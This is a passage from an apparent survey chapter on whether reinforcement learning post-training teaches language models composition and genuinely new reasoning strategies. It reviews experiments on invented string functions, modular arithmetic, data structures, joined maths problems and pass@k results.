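The card game and the navigation task changed the rules but did not require any new chain of steps. In a more direct test of composition, a model learns two operations separately and then has to apply one to the result of the other. RL on the separate operations rarely prepares a model for this. Researchers disagree about whether it is enough to add composed questions to RL and let the model find the solutions itself, or whether the model must first see worked solutions to such questions in pretraining or SFT.

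### Invented string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of characters. The functions have names such as func_15, which don't reveal what they do. For example, func_15 puts marks around every character, so "ab" becomes «a»«b», and func_16 shortens any run of a repeated character to one, so "aab" becomes "ab". Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», but the reverse order gives «a»«a»«b» because the marks separate the two a's.

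Yuan and colleagues first taught the model each of the 25 functions on its own, by rejection fine-tuning. They put a function's code in the prompt, kept the model's correct solutions, and trained the model on those solutions with the code removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn what each function's name stood for. They then divided the functions into two groups. The second stage of training used only one group, and the test used compositions of functions from the other. The model had therefore been trained on every function in the test, but never as part of a composition, as with the facts about Eve and Farid in the invented graph.

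In the second stage, they compared GRPO on single functions, GRPO on compositions of two functions, and rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems. The prompts no longer contained code, and GRPO rewarded only a correct final string.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
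| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

When RL included two-function problems, accuracy on four-function problems also rose, from 1% to about 15%.

Compounding errors cannot explain the failure after RL on single functions. That model was about 90% accurate on one function, so it should have solved about 81% of two-function problems. Its written answers suggest that it mishandled the composition itself. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort answers to three-function problems by type of error. In more than half of them, the model ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and in over a third it misread the nesting. After RL on two-function problems, it never ignored the composition, and most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

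Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems did not remove nesting errors. Yuan and colleagues ran it in several rounds, so GRPO's advantage may come from fresher samples or from penalising wrong answers. The penalty is a plausible cause because many wrong answers shared the same mistake. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast in a transformer pretrained on chains of symbol rewrites, where rejection fine-tuning improved performance early but levelled off below what RL achieved.

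Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice with string functions helps with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers arithmetically to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. They taught the model basic Countdown skills in the first stage but used no Countdown problems in RL. On three-number problems, the model scored about 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single string functions, and 35% after RL on a mixture of one- and two-function string problems. On four-number problems, the model trained on the mixture scored about 6%, while the other versions stayed near zero. A model that had the same string training but no basic Countdown training failed completely, so practice in composing string functions did not make up for missing Countdown skills.

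The transfer is surprising but hard to interpret. Countdown requires the model to search for the right operations, whereas the string problems state which functions to apply. RL on the string problems may have taught the model something broader than composition, such as working carefully through a problem to the end. Park, Kaur and Arora also study Countdown in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* and warn that researchers often confuse composition with generalisation to longer problems. That objection does not apply to the 64% result on two-function problems, which were no longer than the training problems.

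### Two experiments in which RL did not teach composition

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with eleven numbers, 0 to 10. Results wrap round at 11, so 7 + 5 = 1. Each problem uses new symbols for the numbers, so the model cannot rely on memorised sums. In some problems, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In others, it is given the result instead and must find the starting number.

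A solution can run forward from the start or backward from the result, undoing each operation in turn. It is easier to begin from whichever of the two is known. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to train the model on problems with two to five operations, with forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture. They then ran RL on either problems of the same lengths or longer ones. The table gives accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

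| Solutions in SFT | Unknown | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Result | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Start | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Result | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Start | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Result | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Start | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain these results by two mechanisms. In strategy selection, the model learns through RL which of its methods suits each type of problem. The model with both methods learned this within about 40 steps of RL, which accounts for most of its improvement. In strategy improvement, the model becomes more reliable at a method it already has. Strategy improvement took longer and required harder problems than those in SFT. For example, the backward-only model became much better at finding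 the start of long problems after RL on long problems, but worse after RL on short ones.

RL never taught models a method they lacked. Models that had only the unsuitable method scored 9% to 12% before and after RL, close to the one in eleven (9%) expected from random guessing. With eight rollouts per question, guessing would produce at least one correct answer for about half of the questions. The models were therefore probably rewarded often, but for lucky guesses that taught them nothing about how to solve the problem.

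A further experiment joined several problems into one. In a two-part example, the solver must find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1, and then the number that gives 1 when added to that answer, which is 0. One version of the model had SFT on both ordinary and two-part problems, and another had SFT on ordinary problems only. Both then had RL on problems with three to five parts. Accuracy rose substantially in the version that had seen two-part solutions but did not improve in the other, although that version could solve each part.

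Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. "From scratch" needs qualifying, because even the ordinary SFT problems required chains of up to five operations. The model could therefore already use one result in the next step, but it had never practised solving one complete problem, naming the answer and using it in another.

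Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a starker failure in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*. They trained 45-million-parameter transformers from scratch on two operations, replacing every character and moving the first character to the end, which are similar to those in Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles. Every pretraining problem applied one of these operations twice. On problems that used one of each, the model scored 0% both before and after RL on those problems.

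When 2.5% of the pretraining problems were mixed, the model solved 75% of the mixed test problems, and RL added up to 10 points. But that 2.5% is about 1.7 million examples, which used the operations in the same order as the test. The 75% therefore measures accuracy on new strings with a familiar composition, and does not show that a few examples of composition teach the general skill.

Models also failed on chain lengths they had not seen in pretraining. Those pretrained on chains of one or two replacements scored 0% on chains of three, even after RL. Those pretrained on two or three replacements scored 0% on a single replacement, but RL on single replacements then raised accuracy by about 6 points, so a measured score of 0% does not always mean that RL cannot improve the model.

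### Why the results conflict

Ni and colleagues also argue mathematically that RL cannot discover entirely new solutions. They take the penalty formula that Wang, Shen and colleagues applied to single steps in a graph and apply it to whole answers. If the starting model gives correct answers a total probability of zero, RL leaves it at zero. But language models almost never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, and the formula allows very large gains from tiny probabilities. With a penalty strength of 0.05, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, a probability of one in a million would become 99.8%. The practical obstacle is sampling, since a model starting at one in a million would need about 125,000 groups of eight rollouts, on average, to produce one correct answer.

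The formula also treats each question separately, so it does not cover transfer between questions. Kong and colleagues' theory of such transfer models a worked solution as the result of a cascade of hidden choices, each selecting a reusable module, such as a skill. If a question needs two independent choices and the model makes each 10% of the time, it will make both 1% of the time. If RL on other questions raises each choice to 90%, the model will make both 81% of the time, without having trained on that question. Reweighting familiar choices can therefore make a rare combination common, provided that the model has the necessary modules.

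Whether it has them depends on its earlier training, which differed greatly between the experiments.

| Study | Composition before RL | Composed problems in RL | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Ordinary pretraining; only single functions in fine-tuning | Two functions | Large gain |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Ordinary pretraining; chains of operations in SFT, but no joined problems | Three to five parts | None |
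| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | The same, plus two-part problems in SFT | Three to five parts | Large gain |
| Ni and colleagues | Only the same operation twice | One of each operation | None |

Llama's pretraining included a great deal of computer code, where one function is often applied to the output of another. Llama had to learn what func_15 does, but it had already seen the notation for nesting many times. Ni and colleagues' models had no such experience. In their pretraining data, the second operation always matched the first, so a model could succeed without reading the second operation.

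Pretraining is a less convincing explanation for the failure in *Select and Improve*, because Qwen2.5 must also have read many maths problems with several parts. The difficulty of the RL problems may matter more. Yuan and colleagues started with the shortest possible compositions, which their starting model could usually solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with three to five parts, where most rewards may have come from guessing. Ran-Milo and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on long chains without easy examples learned almost nothing from its rewards. This explanation could be tested directly by starting RL on two-part problems, with no two-part solutions in SFT.

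Format could also play a part. The SFT in *Select and Improve* repeated 2,048 examples for 20 epochs, and a model trained so narrowly may keep writing solutions to single problems whatever the question. Yuan and colleagues' model tended to do something similar after learning single functions, but evidently not in every answer, since RL had some correct compositions to reinforce.

The biography experiment fits this account. Before RL, Cheng and colleagues' model could already answer some questions that mixed remembered and supplied facts, though it had seen no worked solutions to such questions. On the evidence so far, RL needs composed problems that the starting model sometimes solves by a sound method, but it does not always need worked solutions to them.

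### Single operations and sequences on data structures

The data structure study by He and colleagues tests more types of composition than the string and arithmetic experiments. A data structure is a way of arranging information, such as an array (an ordered list) or a binary search tree, in which smaller values branch to the left and larger ones to the right. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the array [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task applies further operations to the result. For example, deleting the value at position 0 gives [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

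He and colleagues represent each task as a dependency graph, whose nodes are operations and whose arrows show which results feed into which operations. They define three levels of composition.

| Level | Dependency graph | Task | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill chain | One operation repeated in a line | Successive insertions | Staying accurate over many steps |
| Multi-skill chain | Different operations in a line | Insertions and deletions in random order | Switching between operations |
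| Branch and merge | Separate branches whose results later combine | Building a segment tree | Finding and combining earlier results |

A segment tree stores summaries of parts of a list. For [3, 1, 4, 2], a tree of sums has 4 above the first pair, 6 above the second, and 10 at the top. The two lower sums can be computed in either order, but the top sum depends on both.

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward for the correct final state. One model trained on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and test problems had lengths of up to 30, where length is the number of operations in a composed task or the size of the initial input for a single operation.

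At every level, training on composed tasks improved accuracy on composed tasks and preserved or improved it on single operations. Training on single operations helped much less with composed tasks. It brought marginal gains on repeated insertions, but when the task mixed insertions with deletions, the model stayed close to its starting accuracy however often the operation changed. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern on mixed operations.

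The difference was largest for segment trees. All the models were nearly perfect on single operations, but the accuracy of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the trees grew. The model trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with size. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise reports that RL on isolated maths skills does not reliably carry over to problems that combine them.

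The comparison gives composed training an advantage, because a model that performs 5 to 10 operations per problem practises far more operations in the same number of training steps than a model that performs one. This extra practice could partly explain why it does well on single operations. It cannot easily explain the segment-tree result, because the model trained on single operations had already almost mastered those operations.

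He and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on mixed insertions and deletions. A program wrote the SFT solutions from a fixed template for each operation, which should have made the procedure easy to learn. SFT did well at the training lengths but deteriorated sharply on longer problems, while RL deteriorated less. As in the card-game studies, the training solutions also differed, since SFT used the templated solutions and RL used the model's own attempts.

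Training on composed tasks carried over to some other changes. The models remained fairly robust when He and colleagues made the search trees more lopsided or changed the rule for connecting nodes in a graph. They improved only modestly on tasks that required a new skill, such as storing points in several dimensions or translating a story about clinic appointments into operations on a tree. As with Countdown, practice in composing did not teach the models skills they lacked.

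A small test on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model turns requests into calls to software tools, showed the same asymmetry. Training on requests that needed one call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. But the requests that needed several calls came from the benchmark's "parallel" categories, in which one call does not normally use the result of another, so the test is evidence about handling several calls at once, which is easier than a multi-hop chain.

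### How a model can master single operations and still fail

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry partly by coverage shift: the situations that arise during a composed task may be rare in training on single operations. Let *q*(*c*) be the probability of situation *c* in single-operation training, where a situation includes the operation and its input. Let μₜ(*c*) be its probability at step *t* of a composed task, given no earlier mistake. For a task with *T* steps, the coverage factor is

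$$C_T(q)=\sup_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)},$$

where the supremum picks out the most poorly covered situation. If ε is the model's error rate on single operations, then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong final answer}) \le C_T(q)\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose that 99% of single-operation training problems use short lists and 1% use long ones, and that a model is always right on short lists and always wrong on long ones, so its training error rate is 1%. A ten-step task then uses short lists for nine steps and a long list for the last. The long list appears once per task but has a probability of 0.01 in training, so the coverage factor is 1/0.01, or 100. The bound on the task's error rate is 100 × 1% = 100%, and the model does fail every time.

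Even with perfect coverage, the factor is at least *T* because errors compound, so a 1% error rate guarantees only that a ten-step task fails at most 10% of the time. Unfamiliar inputs add to this risk. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, a function may receive a string full of the marks that func_15 adds, which might have been rare when the model learned each function separately. The types of error they found suggest that misreading the nesting was the larger problem, but gaps in coverage could have contributed.

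Branching tasks can remove the guarantee altogether. When several operations are ready at once, the model must choose among them, which it never has to do when trained on one operation at a time. Then *q*(*c*) is zero, and even perfect accuracy on single operations implies nothing about that choice.

The reverse direction, from composed tasks to single operations, is easier because a composed task begins with a single operation. If a mistake in that first operation always ruins the final answer, a model that fails 20% of composed tasks can get the first operation wrong in at most 20% of them. The same limit applies to separate single-operation tests if they resemble those first steps. Without that resemblance the limit can fail, as it did for Ni and colleagues' models, which had learned to apply two or three replacements but scored 0% when asked for one.

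These results are bounds, so they are consistent with composition failing but do not predict it. They also apply to any model with a given error rate, whether it was trained with SFT or RL, so they do not explain why RL generalised better to long sequences.

### Joining ordinary maths problems

Invented functions and data structures make composition easy to control, but ordinary maths problems can also be joined. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) join two problems with known answers. The first asks for the sum of the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3, and the answer is 7. They call this sum X, replace the number 1 in the second problem with Y, and add that Y is 6 less than X. The second problem's answer stays the same, but the model now has to solve the first problem to find it.

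During GRPO training of Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 maths problems, the share of problems on which every rollout succeeded rose to about 75%. These problems provided no learning signal, so only about 3,000 useful ones remained. Joining easy problems together gets more use out of them, because the combined problems are harder and nobody has to write new ones.

Xu and colleagues compared RL on single problems with RL on pairs, and tested the models on chains of three problems.

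| Starting model | RL on single problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs of problems clearly helped with longer chains. But the models trained on single problems also solved many chains of three, unlike Yuan and colleagues' model after RL on single functions. A likely reason is their extensive pretraining on maths. For models like these, RL on composed problems strengthens an existing ability.

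The pairs also improved accuracy on ordinary problems. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% across four maths benchmarks and two broader ones after RL on single problems, and 30.3% after RL on the same number of pairs. Placing two unlinked problems one after the other lowered the average to 24.8%, and giving the model the first problem's answer left it at 28.0%. The gain therefore depended on the model working out the first answer and using it.

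The reward depended only on the final answer, but models rarely got that right without solving the first problem. The final answer was right and the intermediate value wrong in only 0.43% of the rollouts that Xu and colleagues analysed. A reward was therefore fairly good evidence that the first part was also correct, which was not the case when models guessed among eleven numbers.

Training only on chains of three problems gave an average of 29.8%, slightly below the 30.3% for pairs. A curriculum that moved from single problems to pairs and then to chains of three reached 36.4%, although it continued RL through several stages. The largest model gained 11.5 points from the same number of pairs, but its score after ordinary RL was unusually low, below that of the 14-billion-parameter model. This makes it less certain that the benefit grows with model size.

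### Small gains after training on other compositions

In all these experiments, RL helped most when earlier training had left the model weak at composition. It helps less when SFT already includes many compositions and the test rearranges their parts. Fu and Liu (2026) studied this case in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, using four established benchmarks. In SCAN, models translate commands into actions, so "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS, they translate sentences into logical descriptions of their meaning, and in GeoQuery and CFQ, they translate questions into database queries. Every part and rule in the test appears in training, but not in the same combination.

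Fu and Liu found RL unstable without prior training, so they gave each model some SFT before GRPO. The table gives exact-match accuracy when the reward was 1 for a fully correct output and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, greater length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
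| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, greater length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |
| CFQ, average of three tests | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |

RL did better in every row, but usually by only one to four points. The models still failed on most of SCAN's longer commands, where RL helped most. Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for naming the right parts and arranging them in the right pattern. Overall, it worked about as well as the simple reward, so a lack of detailed feedback was probably not the main obstacle.

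When Fu and Liu's SFT models made mistakes, they often reproduced a combination that was common in training. RL reduced this bias, and the RL models ranked the right answer first more often, but with enough samples per question the SFT models found it about as often. On Yuan and colleagues' five-function problems, by contrast, RL's lead grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. Fu and Liu's starting models could already produce most of the answers that RL made more likely, while Yuan and colleagues' model rarely solved the longer compositions.

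## Problems the starting model almost never solves

Researchers have argued since 2025 about how often RL enables a model to solve problems that the starting model almost never solves. Most of the evidence comes from competition maths, where a solution takes many steps and a computer can check the final answer.

### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models caught up and then moved ahead after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

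The table follows Qwen2.5-7B while GRPO trained it on 2,000 competition problems. The new problems come from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

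RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 99.4%. If RL raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL made the models more likely to use solutions they already had and taught them no new kinds of reasoning. Further tests fit this view. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before RL and 19 after it, and all 19 were among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, an RL model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved. Lucky guesses explain little of the starting model's success, because on the hardest school-level problems it solved, a check by hand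 found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25. The method can also detect when training lets a model solve more problems, since a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

There is weaker support for the broader claim that every solution an RL model uses was already within the starting model's range. That support comes partly from perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The RL model's solutions had low perplexity under the starting model, but Yue and colleagues measured this on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so it can hide one or two very unlikely choices that the solution depends on.

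The amount of training may matter too. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per question from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, although they could run only 220 steps. They left open whether larger-scale RL would overtake the starting model. A model whose total pass@256 falls may still have learned to solve some new problems, because larger losses on other problems can hide those gains.

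Two papers from 2025 took opposite sides on whether RL can make such problems solvable, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe recount in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). *ProRL* argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the starting model misses even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash* stressed that a model learning from its own samples cannot become more likely to produce an answer that it has zero probability of producing. Ni and colleagues made the same argument.

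Cai and colleagues calculate, however, that a model with no success in 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in eleven GRPO groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct one. A model can therefore sometimes learn through RL from problems that count as unsolved in these tests.

### Gains that larger losses hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked results on individual problems during training instead of comparing totals. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems for 20 epochs and tested it on three other benchmarks. Given 256 attempts at each test problem, the starting model solved 711 at least once and never solved 265.

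After two epochs, the model could solve 70 of those 265 problems. By the end of training it could solve only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems it could solve before training. This net loss of 114 problems lowered pass@256 by 11.7 points, although the model had apparently learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

Some of the new successes must be luck. Of the 38 problems, 21 had just one correct answer in 256 attempts. If training had changed nothing, a single success would have been as likely to occur before it as after it, and five successes would all occur after it only 3% of the time. Only three problems had five or more. The losses are more certain, since 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five correct answers before training. The scoring was also lenient, because it accepted a response if any of the answers marked as final was right.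 On this evidence, ordinary RL enables the model to solve a few new problems but leaves it unable to solve many more that it could solve before.

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the effect of a small increase in *p* on pass@*k* is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

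If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in each rollout, the derivative of pass@*k* with respect to *p* is *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). For *k* = 256, this is 256 when *p* is zero, but less than a trillionth when *p* is one in eight. Once a model solves a problem in one in eight rollouts, further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. The training can still concentrate the model on fewer solutions, as policy gradient provably does in the graph task. In these experiments, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two of the benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

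To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal when every rollout fails, so they used a method that gives each wrong answer a negative reward regardless of the other rollouts. This training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and never reinforces a right one. After training, pass@256 was higher than the starting model's on the harder benchmarks.

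It probably helped by making the model try more varied solutions rather than by teaching it a new method. Most of the problems in such a set may already be within the model's reach. If the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight rollouts 87% of the time.

Their full method also trains on problems with a few successes, but gives them less weight. After training, the model's pass@256 was within half a point of the starting model's on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems in a single training run. These results are good evidence that developers can avoid the usual losses, but weak evidence that the method expands the range of problems a model can solve.

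A much larger model also made its new discoveries early in training. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without SFT first. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, and propose that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage of training.

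New reasoning may not explain all of the early rise. The model's maximum answer length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage, so it may also have gained the space to finish solutions it could only begin before. A plateau in one training run is not enough to establish Tang and colleagues' claim that knowledge from pretraining is a "rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve, since different problems or rewards might have produced further discoveries.

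### Providing the first success

If a model learns nothing from a problem because every rollout fails, researchers can train it on a few solutions before using RL. Cai and colleagues did this in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and recorded how many attempts the first success took. They picked problems just within or just beyond what the model could solve, and had a teacher model write solutions that included checks and alternative approaches. They then trained the model on these solutions with SFT, followed by GRPO on a wider range of problems. Each round used only 20 to 43 teacher solutions.

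The table gives pass@256 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easier MATH500.

| Model | Starting model | Ordinary RL | RL with teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

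Scores rose by an average of 9.8 points with teacher solutions and fell by an average of 0.5 points with ordinary RL. But the effect of ordinary RL ranged from a loss of 15 points for Llama to a gain of 14 for Qwen3-8B, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. Yue and colleagues' finding that starting models always end up ahead evidently does not hold for all of these models.

Cai and colleagues also found that 226 of the 538 problems that the five starting models had failed in 256 attempts became solvable. The count for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does not match its published scores, but for the other four models, 173 of 452 problems (38%) still became solvable.

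It's hard to tell how much RL contributed, because Cai and colleagues did not test models trained on the teacher solutions alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises pass@k at every number of attempts. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B was trained on long solutions from a strong reasoning model, yet it solved no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt. A tight limit on answer length could explain this, in which case part of the gain would come from learning to finish within the limit. The experiment does show that RL combined with at most about a hundred teacher solutions per model can enable models to solve many problems they had not solved before.

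Partial credit can also get training past zero reward, without a teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it made. A reward for passing every test would have stayed at zero, so training began by rewarding a program for each test it passed, which gave failed programs a higher reward if they passed more tests. Once some programs passed all the tests, training switched to rewarding only full success. After a long period of almost no full successes, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

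Fu and Liu found that partial credit made little difference, but their models already solved many of the training problems, so they had no long period of zero reward. Partial credit is also harder to give for a multi-hop question than for a program. The final answer is usually a single name, and a trainer can't tell from a wrong name how many hops were right. The trainer would have to check the intermediate steps, which requires knowing the bridge entities.

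### Shortcuts that pretraining did not contain

In all these experiments, the starting model's pretraining data might have included the "new" solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this objection to Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions, and in their own experiment they avoided the problem by pretraining a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an invented system of rules. ICML 2026 lists what appears to be the same study under the title *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.

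Each rule allows one symbol to expand into a string, or the string to contract back into the symbol. For example, b can expand into dff, c into ae, and a into bc. In pretraining, the model saw long chains of random expansions and contractions, one rule at a time. In RL, it was then given a long string and rewarded for contracting the string to the correct single symbol. The reward also required each step to start from the previous step's result, but not to follow the rules.

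The model could write only 256 tokens. The step-by-step solution fits within this limit at difficulty level 1, but each higher level adds a step, so the solution no longer fits. To solve these harder problems, the model must take shortcuts. It can contract bae directly to a, combining two successive contractions (ae to c, then bc to a), or contract dffae to bc, doing two independent contractions at once. None of these shortcuts appeared in pretraining.

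With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL on problems from levels 1 to 3 only, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. Early in training, its successful solutions used mostly single-rule steps. Sequential shortcuts became more common after about 5,000 iterations and had overtaken single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end of training, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

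The control in this experiment was rejection fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same problems. Its performance levelled off below that of RL. Lack of exploration didn't cause this gap, since the model tried many shortcuts, though most broke the rules.

A correct solution can contain a false step that happens to do no harm, and rejection fine-tuning trains the model to repeat it. GRPO also looks at the failures. Suppose *n* of *G* rollouts succeed, and a certain step appears in *a* of the successful rollouts and *b* of the failed ones. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, the push that GRPO gives to that step is proportional to

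$$\frac{a}{n} - \frac{b}{G-n}.$$

If two of eight rollouts succeed, and a false step appears in one success and five failures, the share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 5/6, or −1/3. GRPO therefore makes the step less likely, while rejection fine-tuning makes it more likely because it trains only on the success. This helps to answer a question that *DeepSeekMath* left open. Both methods learned from the model's own samples here, so the advantage of RL must come from how it weights them, most likely because it penalises steps that are common in failures. GRPO also gives extra weight to rare successes, which may have helped.

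During RL, models learned few shortcuts unless pretraining had often shown one contraction directly after another. A control model that saw about as many contractions in total, but fewer in a row, also learned few shortcuts. This agrees with the conclusion from the string and arithmetic experiments that RL needs some earlier exposure to chaining to build on.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits made of gates with invented names. SFT taught the model to remove one gate at a time. Again, some problems were too long to solve this way within the token limit, and the SFT model rarely solved them even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each.

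The model did more than memorise the shortcuts as strings. It correctly applied one shortcut in seven of nine test circuits, although no training problem had required it. The shortcut works because "Y or Y, but not both" is always false, so "X or (Y or Y, but not both)" simplifies to X.

These experiments are the clearest evidence that RL can build procedures the starting model almost never produces. The procedures still combine steps the model had already learned. Pretraining had covered every rule needed for the hardest problems, and the model lacked only a shorter way to apply them.

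### New combinations and new strategies

Finding out whether RL can go further, to a strategy that isn't built from familiar steps in a familiar way, requires tests that separate different kinds of novelty. *OMEGA* does this for maths, using problems generated from templates. It tests models on harder versions of a familiar problem, problems that combine two skills trained separately, and problems where the familiar method becomes impractical.

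The counting problems are an example of the third kind. In training, the model works through cases to count the five-letter words it can make from a few given letters. In the test, it has to count the words of length *n* it can make from three letters, with *n* − 1 copies of each. The easy way, which nothing in training suggests, is to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that would need *n* copies of one letter, leaving 3ⁿ − 3.

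*OMEGA* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. RL improved accuracy on harder versions of familiar problems, but the gains varied widely. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on the two easiest levels of a common-factor problem raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%, but accuracy on the fifth level stayed at 3% even after training on the first four.

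As in the data-structure study, gains on separate skills carried over poorly to problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. One exception was a matrix problem where the starting model already did unusually well on the unfamiliar version, but RL eliminated that success. Repeatedly rewarding a model for one method may cause it to stop using alternatives.

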